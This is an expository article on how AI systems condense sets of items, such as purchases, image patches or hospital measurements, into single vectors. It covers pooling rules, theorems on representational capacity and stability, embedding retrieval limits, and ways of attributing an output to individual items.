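# Interpretable representations of large, mixed sets of items in AI systems

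## From many items to one vector

Many AI systems represent a collection of items as a single vector, or list of numbers, and then act on that vector. For example, a customer of an online shop may have bought dog food, a garden hose, a pram and forty other things over a year. The shop's recommender system condenses these purchases into a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, which it uses to choose what to show next. Engineers call this a user embedding, or user vector. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes such vectors as central to modern recommendation but opaque. Other systems similarly condense a patient's test results, the small image patches of a tissue slide or the documents in a prompt.

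Combining many items into one vector can be very simple. In one experiment, Kozaczuk and colleagues at Amazon had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 invented customers, with a median of 55 orders per customer. A text encoder turned each product into a vector of 768 numbers, and the researchers took the plain average of a customer's product vectors to represent that customer. A customer with five orders and a customer with five hundred each get a single vector of 768 numbers, which doesn't list the individual purchases.

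Several people may want to trace the vector back to the purchases. A customer who sees baby clothes on the home page may ask which order caused this. An engineer may suspect that one gift for a nephew is skewing the vector. An auditor may want to know whether the vector reveals that the customer has just had a child or moved house, even if the shop never uses this information. In medicine, the reasons are more serious. In *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) cite the European Union's data protection regulation, which they interpret as saying that people should have the right to an explanation of a decision. They add that doctors want to see the suspicious region of an image along with the diagnosis.

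### Sets, order and the three-step design

In this field, a set is an unordered collection of any size, and repeats usually count, so two bags of the same dog food are two items. Mathematicians use "set" for collections without repeats and call collections that allow repeats multisets. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu et al., 2018) defines a multiset as a set of distinct elements together with the number of times each one occurs.

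A function on sets must return the same output whatever order the items arrive in, so that f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f(x₃, x₁, x₂). This property is called permutation invariance. An ordinary neural network lacks it because its input is a fixed-length vector in which every position has its own meaning. Xie and Tong (2025), in *Advances in Set Function Learning*, list three remedies. Designers can sort the items into a standard order first, which ties the model to one sorting rule. They can train the network on many shuffled copies of each set, but this makes it only approximately invariant, and ten items already have more than 3.6 million orders. Or they can combine the items with an operation whose result doesn't depend on order, such as addition.

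Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, built their design on addition. It has three steps, which fit into one line:

f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x))

Here X is the set and x runs over its items. The item encoder φ turns each item into a vector, independently of the other items. Pooling, written as the sum Σ, combines these vectors into one pooled vector. The readout ρ turns the pooled vector into the output, such as a diagnosis or a score for a product. Both φ and ρ are usually neural networks, and they are trained together on whole sets, each labeled with the correct output.

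Xie and Tong give the example of the total cost of a set of products: φ multiplies each product's price by its quantity, pooling adds up the results, and ρ returns the sum unchanged. To decide whether an order qualifies for free delivery above $50, ρ would compare the total with 50. Zaheer and colleagues proved that every order-independent function has this form as long as the items come from a countable universe, meaning one whose members could in principle be listed one by one.

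Deep Sets also tests the design on a toy task, adding up digits. The model and two recurrent networks, which read items one after another, were trained on sets of at most ten digits and then tested on much larger ones. The Deep Sets model was far more accurate. When the digits were handwritten images, its remaining errors were about as frequent as one would expect from misreading single digits. If each image has a 1 percent chance of being misread, a set of 50 contains at least one misread digit about 40 percent of the time.

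### Four ways to pool

Addition is only one way to combine the items' vectors. *On permutation-invariant neural networks*, a survey by Kimura, Shimizu and colleagues (2024), concludes that the behavior of these networks is sensitive to the choice. The mean divides the sum by the number of items. The maximum takes the largest value in each coordinate separately, so the pooled vector can have one number from the dog food and the next from the pram. PointNet, a well-known network for clouds of 3D points, pools by maximum.

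Sum, mean and maximum are fixed rules. Ilse and colleagues wanted one that training could adjust, and proposed a weighted average in which a small neural network sets the weights:

z = Σₖ aₖhₖ, where aₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) and sₖ = wᵀ tanh(Vhₖ)

The item encoder produces the vector hₖ for item k. The learned matrix V transforms hₖ, and tanh squashes each resulting number into the range from −1 to 1. The learned vector w, turned from a column into a row (ᵀ) for the multiplication, then reduces these numbers to one score, sₖ. Taking the exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total over all items j makes the shares add up to 1. Together, these two steps are called softmax. The share aₖ is the attention weight of item k, and z is the pooled vector. If three items score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of about 0.79 and the other two split the remaining 0.21 equally.

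The appeal of attention weighting is clearest for large sets. In a plain mean of 1,000 readings, each counts for a thousandth, regardless of its importance. Horn, Moor and colleagues (2019), in *Set Functions for Time Series*, give this as their reason for weighting hospital measurements by attention, which lets training push the weights of irrelevant readings toward zero.

### What each rule loses

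Every pooling rule maps some different sets to the same vector. A small example with three possible items, a = (1,0), b = (0,1) and c = (1,1), is enough to show which sets those are.

| Set | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | (2,2) | (2/3, 2/3) | (1,1) |
| {c, c} | (2,2) | (1,1) | (1,1) |
| {a, b} | (1,1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1,1) |
| {a, a, b, b} | (2,2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1,1) |

Suppose items a, b and c have the vectors (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The collections {a, b, c} and {c, c} both sum to (2,2), although their means differ. Taking the mean instead gives (0.5, 0.5) for both {a, b} and {a, a, b, b}, which have different sums. The maximum of each coordinate gives (1,1) for all four collections.

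A better item encoder fixes some of these failures. Suppose φ gives each kind of item its own coordinate, so that a becomes (1,0,0), b becomes (0,1,0) and c becomes (0,0,1). The sums are now (1,1,1), (0,0,2), (1,1,0) and (2,2,0), which are all different, and each gives the count of every item in its set. The mean still gives (1/2, 1/2, 0) for both {a, b} and {a, a, b, b}, and the maximum gives (1,1,0) for both. Xu and colleagues proved the general result for multisets of bounded size from a countable universe. With a suitable encoder, the sum preserves the full multiset, the mean preserves only the proportions, and the maximum preserves only which distinct items are present.

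Xu and colleagues also showed that a single linear layer followed by ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) is not a suitable encoder if it has no constant term. When the items are positive numbers, such a layer only rescales them, so {1, 3} and {2, 2}, which both sum to 4, still have equal sums after encoding, whatever the layer has learned.

Attention pooling with softmax weights, like the mean, cannot distinguish sets that contain the same items in the same proportions. Suppose the learned scores give each a three times the weight of each b. In {a, b} the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, and in {a, a, b, b} they are 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. The pooled vector is (0.75, 0.25) both times. *Improving Attention Mechanism in Graph Neural Networks via Cardinality Preservation* (Zhang and Xie, 2019) proves that such sets always get the same vector, and that for any other pair, some choice of encoder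 and weights gives different vectors. *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example from systems that answer questions about pictures. If one image contains a star and another contains two identical stars, the weighted average is the same for both, so the rest of the system cannot tell how many stars there are.

The count is easy to restore. Zhang and Xie either add an unweighted sum to the attention average or multiply the average by a function of the number of items. On an artificial task, deciding whether a node in a network belongs to a triangle, the added sum raised accuracy from 78.4 to 91.3 percent. *GNN-VPA* (2024) proposes dividing the sum by the square root of the set size instead of by the size. This gives about (0.71, 0.71) for {a, b} and (1, 1) for {a, a, b, b}, so the result still depends on the count.

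A related problem arises in language models that process long documents in portions. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) points out that the averages of two portions do not determine their joint average. If one portion averages 1 and the other averages 0, the joint average is 1/2 when the portions are equally large but 3/4 when the first holds three records and the second holds one. Keeping the numerator and denominator of each average separately solves this problem.

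How much accuracy mean pooling loses by discarding counts depends on the task. Xu and colleagues study graph neural networks, which update each node of a network by pooling the vectors of its neighbors, so every neighborhood is a set. On two collections of Reddit networks in which all nodes carry the same feature, mean pooling scored 50 percent with two classes and 20 percent with five, the same as guessing. Sum pooling scored 92.4 and 57.5 percent. On another collection, IMDB-MULTI, both methods scored 52.3 percent. When features are diverse and rarely repeat, proportions carry nearly as much information as counts, and this may often be the case for a shop with a huge catalog.

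### Letting items interact before pooling

In the three-step design, a rope gets the same vector whether the rest of the basket is climbing shoes or dog toys. A good enough readout could in principle account for the other items afterwards. But *Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) found that in practice such networks struggle with tasks such as clustering points, where the role of each point depends on all the others.

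Their remedy is to first update each item's vector using the other items in the set. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector for every item. The dot product of one item's query with another item's key (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) measures how relevant the second item is to the first. Softmax turns these scores into weights, and the network combines the weighted average of the values with the first item's vector. A small network, the same for every item, then processes each vector. Each item still has one vector, but the rope's vector now depends on the climbing shoes. Repeating these steps in further layers lets the network represent relations among three or more items.

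Comparing every item with every other takes a lot of computation for large sets, since 1,000 items need a million comparisons. Lee and colleagues therefore offer a block that needs fewer comparisons by using a small number of extra learned vectors, called inducing points. Attention first passes information from the items to the inducing points, then back to the items. With 20 inducing points, each pass takes 20,000 comparisons. The final pooling step also uses attention, with one or more learned "seed" vectors as queries. Each seed produces one pooled vector.

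"Set Transformer" compares pooling rules by testing how well networks predict the largest number in a set. In networks that processed each item separately before pooling, the average error was 2.13 with mean pooling, 1.90 with sum pooling, and 0.14 with maximum pooling, which takes the largest value by design. The Set Transformer came close to maximum pooling, with an error of 0.21, without a rule made for the task.

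Interaction between items makes the result harder to trace back to each item. After one round, the vector in the rope's position partly represents the shoes, so a weight of 0.6 on that vector is not a weight of 0.6 on the rope.

### Bags and instances

Often only the whole set has a label, not each item. A hospital archive, for example, may record that a slide contains a tumor but not where. Multiple instance learning is training on such data. The set is called a "bag" and its items "instances". In the standard version, which Ilse and colleagues use, each instance has a hidden label of 0 or 1, and the bag has label 1 if at least one of its instances does, so a slide is positive even if only one of its thousands of patches is malignant.

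There are two ways to build such a model. In the instance-level approach, the item encoder is a classifier that scores every patch, and pooling combines the scores directly into the output. If pooling takes the maximum, the highest-scoring patch determines the output, and readers can look up which patch it was. But this classifier is trained without patch labels, and Ilse and colleagues cite earlier findings that its accuracy on single patches is low. The embedding-level approach pools vectors first and classifies the pooled vector. It tends to do better on whole bags but doesn't score individual patches.

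Ilse and colleagues proposed attention pooling as a bridge between these approaches. The model classifies the pooled vector and also gives each patch a weight, so a pathologist can view the weights as a map over the image. Ilse and colleagues carefully call the weights a proxy for patch scores, since only tests can show whether attention weights explain outputs.

### Mixed sets

So far the items have all been of one kind. A hospital patient's data include heart rates every few minutes, a daily blood test and perhaps one scan. These items differ in their features, scales and frequency. Researchers call such a set heterogeneous.

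Horn and colleagues handle this by representing each measurement as a triple of time, value and type label. In their example, a heart rate of 60 half an hour after admission is (0.5, 60, 1), and a blood pressure of 85 after 1.7 hours is (1.7, 85, 2). The set can then be unordered without losing the timeline, because each item includes its time. *TEE4EHR* (2024), a later model for health records, encodes observations the same way.

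Another solution is to give each type of item its own encoder. *Deep Multi-Modal Sets* (Reiter, Jia and colleagues, 2020) turns an advertisement into a set with one vector for the whole image, one for its text and one for each face or object in it. These vectors start out with different lengths (2,048 numbers for the image, 768 for the text and 256 for a face), and joining them end to end can let the longest type dominate the model. The encoders therefore all output vectors of the same length, which is 32 numbers for the advertisements. If there is no face, the set has one item fewer.

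Giving all vectors the same length does not correct for some types of item appearing more often than others. In a mean of 60 heart rates and one potassium test, the potassium test has a weight of 1/61, or 1.6 percent. A sum does not shrink the potassium vector, but it adds 60 heart-rate vectors to it. Attention can correct the imbalance if training finds the right weights. Giving each type equal weight is not always right because, as Horn and colleagues note, how often somebody takes a measurement can itself be informative.

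Grouping avoids some of the crowding. *Neural networks for boosted di-τ identification* (2023), a particle-physics paper, describes a network that processes each type of input as its own set with its own attention pool, so that a numerous type cannot dominate a rare one in a shared average. Each block of the network also computes the mean, sum and maximum and passes on all three, which avoids relying on a single pooling rule. At Pinterest, *PinnerSage* (2020) uses clustering to replace the single user vector with several, and represents each cluster by a medoid, which is an actual member of the cluster rather than an average. The paper reports significant gains in large live tests. A medoid is also easier to trace than a mean, since an engineer can look at the item it came from.

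Reiter and colleagues suggest another way to trace a pooled vector back to the types of items in a mixed set. With maximum pooling, each coordinate of the vector comes from one identifiable item (ties aside), so they count the coordinates each type supplied and treat that count as the type's importance. They concede that other pooling rules sometimes perform better. The count can also overstate a type's importance, because the readout may ignore the coordinates that type supplied.

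### Recoverability and contribution

Kozaczuk and colleagues say that opaque user vectors make it hard to explain why a customer got a particular recommendation and to audit what the vector contains. An auditor is concerned with recoverability, or how far the items, or facts about them, can be read back out of the pooled vector. The customer with the baby clothes is asking about contribution, the share of a given output that is due to one item. An item can be recoverable without contributing to a given output, and vice versa.

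Suppose the user vector counts purchases by department, with 6 for pets, 2 for garden and 1 for baby goods, and a readout for pet-food offers uses only the first number. The pram can be recovered from the vector, but it contributes nothing to the offers, and deleting it from the history would change none of them. The auditor should still care about it, because another team could later attach a different readout to the same vector.

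Three products in a shopping basket cost $40, $35 and $25, for a total of $100. The first product contributes exactly $40, but the total alone doesn't reveal that the basket held a $40 product, because many other baskets also cost $100.

An item's contribution is also hard to measure when other items can substitute for it. For example, if the output is free delivery above $50 and any two of the three products cost at least $60 together, delivery stays free when any one product is removed. By that test, no product contributed anything, even though removing all three would end the free delivery. Some rule has to divide the credit among such items, and the best-known proposal is Shapley values, which come from game theory.

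## Theorems on how much one vector can represent

Zaheer and colleagues proved a universality theorem that covers all order-independent functions on sets drawn from a countable universe. Their proof encodes each set as a single number.

### Packing a set into one number

The proof starts by numbering all possible items. Suppose a shop lists a pram as item 1, dog food as item 2 and a garden hose as item 3. The item encoder turns item n into 4⁻ⁿ, so the pram becomes 1/4, the dog food 1/16 and the hose 1/64. A basket with the pram and the hose sums to 1/4 + 1/64 = 0.265625, which is 0.101 in base 4. The first and third digits after the point are 1 because items 1 and 3 are in the basket. The readout can decode the basket from these digits and return the output that the function f assigns to it.

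This last step works with any encoder that makes pooling injective, meaning that different sets get different sums. The readout can then undo the pooling and apply f, so the model can represent any f.

The base-4 code fails when items repeat, because four bags of dog food add up to 4/16, the same as one pram. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) fixes this by giving each item its own prime number and encoding the item as minus the logarithm of that prime. Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the primes, and every whole number has only one prime factorization. If the pram is 2, dog food 3 and the hose 5, then only a basket of two bags of dog food and one hose gives 3 × 3 × 5 = 45.

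Nobody could build a useful system this way, because a standard 64-bit number has only 53 significant binary digits, enough for about 27 products in the base-4 code. After that, adding another product no longer changes the stored sum. The underlying problem is that the encoding is not continuous. A function is continuous if small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, and neural networks with the usual activation functions can compute only continuous functions. Wagstaff and colleagues proved that for some functions on sets of fractions, any encoder that represents the set as one number must be discontinuous at every fraction. The theorem for countable universes is therefore correct but has little practical relevance to neural networks.

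### One dimension per item

For items that are real numbers, with a continuous encoder and readout, Zaheer and colleagues proved their result only for sets of a fixed size M, using M + 1 dimensions. They conjectured that it holds in general, but Wagstaff and colleagues showed that the conjecture fails under continuity. They also showed that the pooled vector needs at least M dimensions to represent every continuous order-independent function on sets of up to M real numbers, and that M dimensions are enough.

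M dimensions are enough for a set of M numbers because the encoder can turn each number x into its powers (x, x², …, xᴹ), and the sums of these powers determine the set. For two numbers, the pooled vector holds their sum and the sum of their squares. If it is (8, 34), the product of the numbers must be (8² − 34)/2 = 15, and the only two numbers with sum 8 and product 15 are 3 and 5. The numbers can also be recovered for larger M, and they change continuously with the pooled vector.

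The proof that fewer dimensions are not enough considers a model that returns the exact maximum of sets of every size up to M. If two sets of the same size have the same pooled vector, the readout gives the same output for both, so they have the same largest item. Removing that item from both sets subtracts the same encoded vector from both sums, so the smaller sets also have equal sums and therefore the same largest item. Repeating this shows that the two original sets are identical, so the pooling step must be injective. But M numbers can vary in M independent directions, and no continuous map can send an M-dimensional region into fewer dimensions without sending some distinct points to the same point.

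A sum-pooling model that computes the maximum exactly must therefore keep every item recoverable from its pooled vector, even though its output depends only on the largest one. An auditor who recovered all the items from the vector would not learn from this which of them affected the output.

Some functions need fewer dimensions. The sum of the items needs one, and their mean needs only two even when set sizes vary, one for the sum and one for the count. Wagstaff and colleagues proved a similar bound for maximum pooling, so switching to it doesn't remove the limit.

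### When an approximation is enough

In practice, nobody needs the exact maximum. In a later paper, Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, describe an approximation that needs only one dimension:

max(X) ≈ (1/a) log Σ exp(ax)

The exponential makes the largest item dominate the sum, and more so as a grows. For the set {0.9, 0.5, 0.2} and a = 10, the formula gives 0.902. The error is at most log(M)/a, which is about 0.046 for 100 items and a = 100. A single sum is therefore enough to approximate the maximum closely, even though no function is harder to represent exactly.

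Even when small errors are allowed, some functions of just two items need a pooled vector with more than one dimension. Take two numbers between −1 and 1, and let f be the distance between them, minus 1. Then f is 1 for {1, −1} and −1 for any pair of equal numbers. If the pooled vector has only one dimension, the average of φ(1) and φ(−1) lies between these two values, so a continuous φ must equal this average at some point x between −1 and 1. The pairs {1, −1} and {x, x} then have the same sum, so the readout must return the same output for both. Since the correct outputs are 1 and −1, the error is at least 1 for one of the pairs, so the worst-case error is no better than that of a model that always returns 0.

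Wagstaff and colleagues extended this to every M, using a function that sorts the items from largest to smallest and alternately adds and subtracts them. If a Deep Sets model has even one dimension fewer than M, its worst error on this function is at least as large as the error of a constant guess. By continuity, the error is also large for all sets close to the worst one.

The two-item case also shows that pooling cannot add information. The readout receives only the pooled vector, so if pooling maps two sets to the same vector, no readout can tell them apart, whatever its size or training. Neither can any tool that an auditor applies to the vector.

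Wagstaff and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters for ordinary data by training networks to predict the median of a set. They varied the set size and the number of pooled dimensions, and averaged each result over 500 training runs. For every set size, the error fell as they added dimensions and then leveled off. The number of dimensions at which it leveled off rose roughly in line with the set size, as the theorem suggests, but was less than M. They attribute this to the networks learning to estimate the median of numbers drawn from a familiar distribution, which doesn't require keeping every number. The theorem covers all possible functions and the worst possible sets, so a real task may need far fewer dimensions.

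### Items with many features

So far each item has been a single number. A product or an image patch has many features, and if the encoder treats each feature separately, the pooled vector doesn't record which values belong to the same item. For example, the sets {(1,1), (2,2)} and {(1,2), (2,1)} have the same pooled vector, because both contain the values 1 and 2 in each feature.

A traditional solution is to also include products of features. For N items with D features each, this takes C(N+D, N) − 1 dimensions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 10 items and 10 features that is 184,755 dimensions, and with 20 of each it is about 138 billion.

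The results of two later papers seem to conflict on whether such growth is necessary. Zweig and Bruna (2022), in *Exponential Separations in Symmetric Neural Networks*, constructed a function for which Deep Sets needs a pooled vector whose dimension grows exponentially with the smaller of D and √N. The function has a mean square of 1, and with fewer dimensions the mean squared error is at least 1/12, however large the encoder and readout are. A model that encodes pairs of items instead of single items can approximate the same function with one pooled number and moderately sized networks.

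Their argument is easiest to follow for items with one feature. Zweig and Bruna express functions through power sums (the sum of the items, the sum of their squares and so on) and consider only the terms that multiply two power sums together. The coefficients of these terms form a table with N/2 rows and N/2 columns. A model with L pooled numbers can only produce a table of rank at most L, meaning that at most L of its rows are independent. They choose a function whose table has equal numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so all its rows are independent. The squared error is then at least 1 − 2L/N, which is 0.5 for 100 items and 25 pooled numbers. When items have many features, there is a power sum for every way of multiplying powers of the features, so the table and the number of dimensions needed both grow exponentially.

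*Polynomial Width Is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-Dimensional Features* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proves that N⁴D² dimensions are enough to represent every continuous function on such sets exactly. The encoder first takes many weighted combinations of the features, which preserves the link between values of the same item. In the example above, the combination "first feature plus ten times the second" gives {11, 22} for one set and {21, 12} for the other. The encoder then distinguishes the sets using powers or exponentials of such combinations. For 20 items with 20 features, N⁴D² is 64 million, compared with 138 billion under the older result. For 10 items with 10 features, it is 1 million, compared with 184,755, so the newer result is better only for larger sets.

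The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the networks. Zweig and Bruna work with complex numbers and allow only analytic activation functions, which a power series describes around every point. This excludes ReLU, which has a corner at zero, and even taking the real part of a complex number. Wang and colleagues consider this restriction too strict for practical networks and accept any continuous readout, including one that undoes the pooling and then computes f.

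Both papers count only the dimensions of the pooled vector, whereas an engineer would also count the size of the readout. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their readout may be very complex in practice. A vector of moderate length can therefore hold everything about a set and still be of little use if the network needed to interpret it is enormous. Encoding pairs may still be better for a function that depends on pairs, even though Zweig and Bruna's exponential gap disappears without their assumption about activations.

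### Keeping different sets apart

An injective pooling step gives different sets different vectors, but the vectors may be almost the same. For example, if an encoder turns x into (x, x²), the pooled vector is (0, 0.0002) for {−0.01, 0.01} and (0, 0) for {0, 0}. The items differ by 0.01 each, but the pooled vectors differ by only 0.0002, which a little rounding or noise can hide.

Bi-Lipschitz stability rules this out. It requires two positive constants c and C such that, for all sets X and Y,

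c · W(X, Y) ≤ ‖E(X) − E(Y)‖ ≤ C · W(X, Y)

E(X) is the pooled vector and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to move the items of one set onto those of the other. For sets of equal size, a simple version is the smallest total distance over all ways of pairing up their items. From {1, 4} to {2, 6}, the best pairing moves 1 to 2 and 4 to 6, for a total of 3. The ratio C/c limits how much the map can distort distances. Amir and Dym (2025) point out in *Fourier Sliced-Wasserstein Embedding for Multisets and Measures* that this limit also makes it safer to run clustering or nearest-neighbor search on the vectors, since both rely on distances.

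Smooth and piecewise-linear versions of Deep Sets fail in opposite ways. A smooth encoder, such as a sigmoid network, can be injective if it has enough dimensions. But a smooth curve is nearly straight close up, so if two items start at the same point and move a small, equal distance in opposite directions, their effects nearly cancel, as happened with {−0.01, 0.01}. Therefore, no smooth encoder can be bi-Lipschitz.

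A ReLU network is piecewise linear, made of straight pieces joined at corners. In *On the (Non) Injectivity of Piecewise Linear Janossy Pooling*, Reshef and Dym (2025) recall a short proof that summing its outputs over a set's items is never injective. If two different items x and y lie on the same straight piece, replacing both with their midpoint leaves the sum unchanged. They also note that ReLU versions often separate sets better in experiments than smooth ones, although only the smooth ones can be injective.

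Janossy pooling encodes several items at once by applying a function to every ordered group of k items and adding up or averaging the results. With k = 1 it is Deep Sets. With k = 2 and four items, it covers 12 ordered pairs. In Wagstaff and colleagues' example, an encoder that receives pairs of ingredients can detect that garlic and vanilla clash. The amount of computation grows quickly, since 55 purchases make 2,970 ordered pairs and 157,410 ordered triples. Attention between items is closely related to the case k = 2.

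Reshef and Dym proved that piecewise-linear Janossy pooling is never injective if k is smaller than the set size and the items can vary along a line. They first show that some set of distinct numbers always has all its ordered groups within one linear piece of the function. Small changes to the items then cancel if they satisfy k equations, which is always possible with more than k items. For k = 2 and three items, the changes cancel if the largest and smallest items rise by 0.01 and the middle one falls by 0.02. For example, {0.375, 0.25, 0.125} and {0.385, 0.23, 0.135} have the same pooled vector if all pairs fall within one piece.

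However, even a ReLU version of Deep Sets can be injective and bi-Lipschitz if the items in every set stay a minimum distance apart and the possible sets form a closed, bounded collection. The closer the items can get to each other, the more computation this takes. Reshef and Dym checked 1,000 small molecules from a chemistry dataset and found that the smallest distance between two atoms was always at least a tenth of the largest. Dense 3D scans are harder because their points can nearly touch. The negative theorem doesn't apply to a shop with a finite catalog, because there is no continuous range of products between a pram and dog food.

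Other designs achieve both properties by sorting. For fixed-size sets of single numbers, sorting the numbers preserves distances exactly, up to a constant factor. For items with many features, one can project the items onto several random directions and sort the results for each direction. Sets of different sizes are harder to handle. Copying the items until all sets are equally large would take 232,792,560 entries per set for sets of up to 20 items, because that is the smallest number divisible by every integer from 1 to 20.

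Amir and Dym's Fourier Sliced-Wasserstein embedding gets around this. For each coordinate of the output, it does the following:

- It projects all items onto one random direction, which turns each item into a number.
- It arranges these numbers as a rising staircase between 0 and 1, with one equally wide step per item. This is the quantile function Q(t).
- It multiplies the staircase by a cosine wave of random frequency ξ and computes 2(1 + ξ) ∫ Q(t) cos(2πξt) dt.

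For example, the items in the sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} are already single numbers. At frequency 0, the result is twice the mean, which is 5 for both sets. At frequency 1/2, it is −2.86 for {1, 4} and −0.95 for {2, 3}. The staircase runs from 0 to 1 regardless of the set's size, so the method ignores counts, as the mean does, unless one adds a coordinate for the set size.

For sets of up to N items with d features each, 2Nd + 1 random coordinates make the embedding injective and bi-Lipschitz with probability 1. No continuous method can be injective with fewer than Nd. For a shopper in the Amazon experiment with 55 orders of 768 numbers each, a continuous embedding would need at least 42,240 dimensions to be injective, and 84,481 would be enough. The user vector has only 768, far too few for a general guarantee. This doesn't prove that any two real baskets get the same vector, because the limits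 apply to items that can take any value.

| Design | Different sets get different vectors | Bi-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets with smooth encoder | Yes, with a suitable encoder and enough dimensions | No |
| Deep Sets with ReLU | No, unless items stay apart | No, unless items stay apart |
| Piecewise-linear Janossy pooling, k below set size | Not in general | Not in general |
| Sorted random projections | Yes, for sets of fixed size | Yes, for sets of fixed size |
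| Fourier Sliced-Wasserstein | Yes, with a coordinate for size if counts matter | Yes, for equally weighted items |

The last entry has a limit that matters for attention. Amir and Dym proved that if items can have arbitrary weights, no finite-dimensional embedding is bi-Lipschitz, even when the items stay within a bounded region.

In their experiments, stability helped small networks most. They replaced PointNet's maximum pooling with their embedding and classified 3D objects into 40 categories. Their network with about 31,000 parameters was 83.5 percent accurate, compared with 54.1 percent for a PointNet with 35,000. Above 300,000 parameters, the two were within a few percentage points of each other, so a large network can apparently make up for a poor pooling rule on this task.

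The upper half of the definition is useful by itself because it limits how far a small change to one item can move the pooled vector. *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks for Sets* (Nikolentzos and Skianis, 2025) compared common pooling rules under three measures of distance between sets. Sum, mean and maximum each had such a limit for only one of the three measures. Attention had none, because changing an item can also change its weight. Suppose two items have the values 0 and 1,000 and equal scores, so their weighted average is 500. Raising the second item's score by 0.1 moves the average to about 525, and with larger values it would move further.

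### Using one vector to select items

Search engines and recommenders also use single vectors to choose items. They turn a query into a vector, take its dot product with every document's vector and return the k documents with the highest scores. Some combinations of documents may then be impossible to return. Suppose k is 2 and four documents have the one-dimensional vectors 1, 2, 3 and 4. A positive query returns 3 and 4, a negative query returns 1 and 2, and no query returns any of the other four pairs. In two dimensions, all six pairs can be returned, for example if three documents are at the corners of a triangle and the fourth is in the middle.

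Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied how this limit grows with the number of dimensions. They adjusted the vectors directly, without a language model, trying to make every pair of documents the top two for some query. For each number of dimensions, this stopped working above a certain number of documents. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that number at about 500,000 for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

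These numbers describe what the optimization could achieve, and exact arithmetic can do much better. If document t has the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴), the query for documents i and j can be the coefficients of −(t − i)²(t − j)², leaving out the constant. Apart from that constant, i and j score 0 and all other documents score below 0, so four dimensions are enough to select every pair from any number of documents. Stability is again a problem, though. Among 46 documents, a query for 10 and 11 gives document 12 a score of −4 and document 46 a score of −1,587,600, so a tiny relative error can rank the wrong document first.

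Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. Its 50,000 short documents list things that people like, and its 1,000 queries ask who likes a certain thing. Each query has two correct documents, drawn from a group of 46 that can form 1,035 pairs. The task is trivial for a person, but leading embedding models found less than 20 percent of the correct documents in their top 100 results. BM25, an old method that matches words, found nearly all of them.

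LIMIT is strong evidence that the tested models struggle with arbitrary combinations, but weaker evidence that their vectors are too short. By the paper's extrapolation, 512 dimensions are enough to represent every pair from far more than 50,000 documents, so longer vectors alone may not fix the problem. Systems that keep one vector per word or item avoid part of the problem but need more storage.

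### From existence to training

The theorems show that suitable encoders and readouts exist, but Wagstaff and colleagues stress that training may not find them. They add that a network may be easier to train with a pooled vector of more than M dimensions, even when M would be enough. They are therefore not surprised that practical networks tend to be more elaborate than the three-step design in the proofs.

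An injective encoding isn't necessarily readable either. The power sums (8, 34) completely determine the set {3, 5}, but neither number represents the 3 or the 5 alone. Changing the 3 to a 4 changes both numbers, to (9, 41). With two items, a person can recover the set by solving a quadratic equation. With five or more, no general formula uses only arithmetic and roots, so reading the items from the vector can require a numerical search even when it encodes them exactly.

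## When an item's contribution is well defined

An item's contribution is well defined in an additive model, where the output is a sum of one term per item, just as a $100 bill is the sum of prices of $40, $35 and $25. The three-step design is additive if it uses sum pooling and a linear readout. Removing an item from the full set then changes the output by the same amount as adding it to an empty set, so every sensible way of assigning credit gives the same answer.

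The terms still need a baseline because, as Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) point out in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, one can add a constant to one term and subtract it from another without changing any prediction. Suppose a risk score is the sum of a potassium term and a heart-rate term, and a certain patient's terms are 4 and 1. A second model could subtract 3 from every patient's potassium term and add 3 to every patient's heart-rate term, making this patient's terms 1 and 4. The two models always predict the same risk, but potassium appears to matter more in the first and heart rate in the second. Measuring each term against a reference patient's term removes this difference. If the reference patient's potassium term is 3 in the first model, it is 0 in the second, so potassium contributes 1 point in both.

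The empty set is often a natural baseline for sets, but with mean pooling, an item's contribution depends on how one removes it. The average of the three prices is $33.33. Setting the $40 price to zero lowers the average by $13.33, whereas deleting the product lowers it by only $3.33, because the average then gives more weight to the other two prices.

### Two positives and one negative

When items interact, the credit each one gets depends on the rule used to divide it. For example, suppose a detector outputs 1 if a set contains at least one positive item and 0 otherwise. It outputs 1 for a tissue slide with two malignant patches and one healthy patch, but three common rules each divide the credit for that output differently.

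| Rule | First malignant patch | Second malignant patch | Healthy patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one item at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test each item alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Leave-one-out, which removes one item at a time, shows whether the output depends on any single item. Here it doesn't, because either malignant patch alone is enough to trigger the detector. Testing each item alone shows which items can trigger the detector, so it is more useful to a pathologist who wants to mark every malignant area. The Shapley value divides the output of 1 among the items, so it suits someone who needs credits that add up to the output.

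*Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) proposes the first two rules for bags of instances, which it calls "One Removed" and "Single", and also combines them. It assumes the instances are independent. Averaging the two results here would give 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which matches the Shapley values. With ten malignant patches, however, the average would still be 1/2 for each, while the Shapley value would fall to 1/10. A patch that would trigger the detector by itself can therefore have a low Shapley value because many other patches would trigger it too.

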